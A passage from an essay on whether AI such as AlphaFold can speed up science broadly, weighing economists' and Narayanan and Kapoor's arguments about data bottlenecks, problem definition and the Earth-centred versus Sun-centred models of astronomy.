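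The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) also expect uneven effects. In *AI in Science*, they describe AI as a tool for searching very large sets of possible combinations, and they expect it to augment scientists instead of fully automating them. They contrast biology, which has plenty of data, with physics, where results that contradict current theory are scarce. They count AlphaFold among the strong aids for designing research and see less obvious benefits from tools that suggest new questions.

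A critic of Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that not all of science looks like structure prediction. If researchers can divide a large problem into pieces that each have a fixed question and answers that can be scored quickly, AI could still take over one piece after another. People can also create these conditions where they are missing, as they did by building the Protein Data Bank and CASP. A government that wanted an AlphaFold for another subject could pay for a similar archive and contest.

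This is the strongest argument for treating AlphaFold as the first of many, but it has two problems. The first is cost and time, since the protein archive took about half a century to build. The second is that speeding up the easy parts may not speed up the whole process. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a motorway when the queue is at the toll booth.

Some important scientific questions were not clearly defined until someone answered them. Before plate tectonics, geologists tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and more data on cooling would not have shown them that continents move. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* raises a similar doubt about ever larger databases, comparing them to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story that is as big as the country it shows. But it grants that AlphaFold has made something like that map useful in biology.

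Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is astronomy. The Earth-centred model predicted the movements of the planets very well because astronomers kept adding small corrections to it. The Sun-centred model was about as accurate and much simpler. A blind contest that scored predicted positions, as CASP does, would have ranked the two models about equal, and astronomers would have had to choose between them on other grounds.
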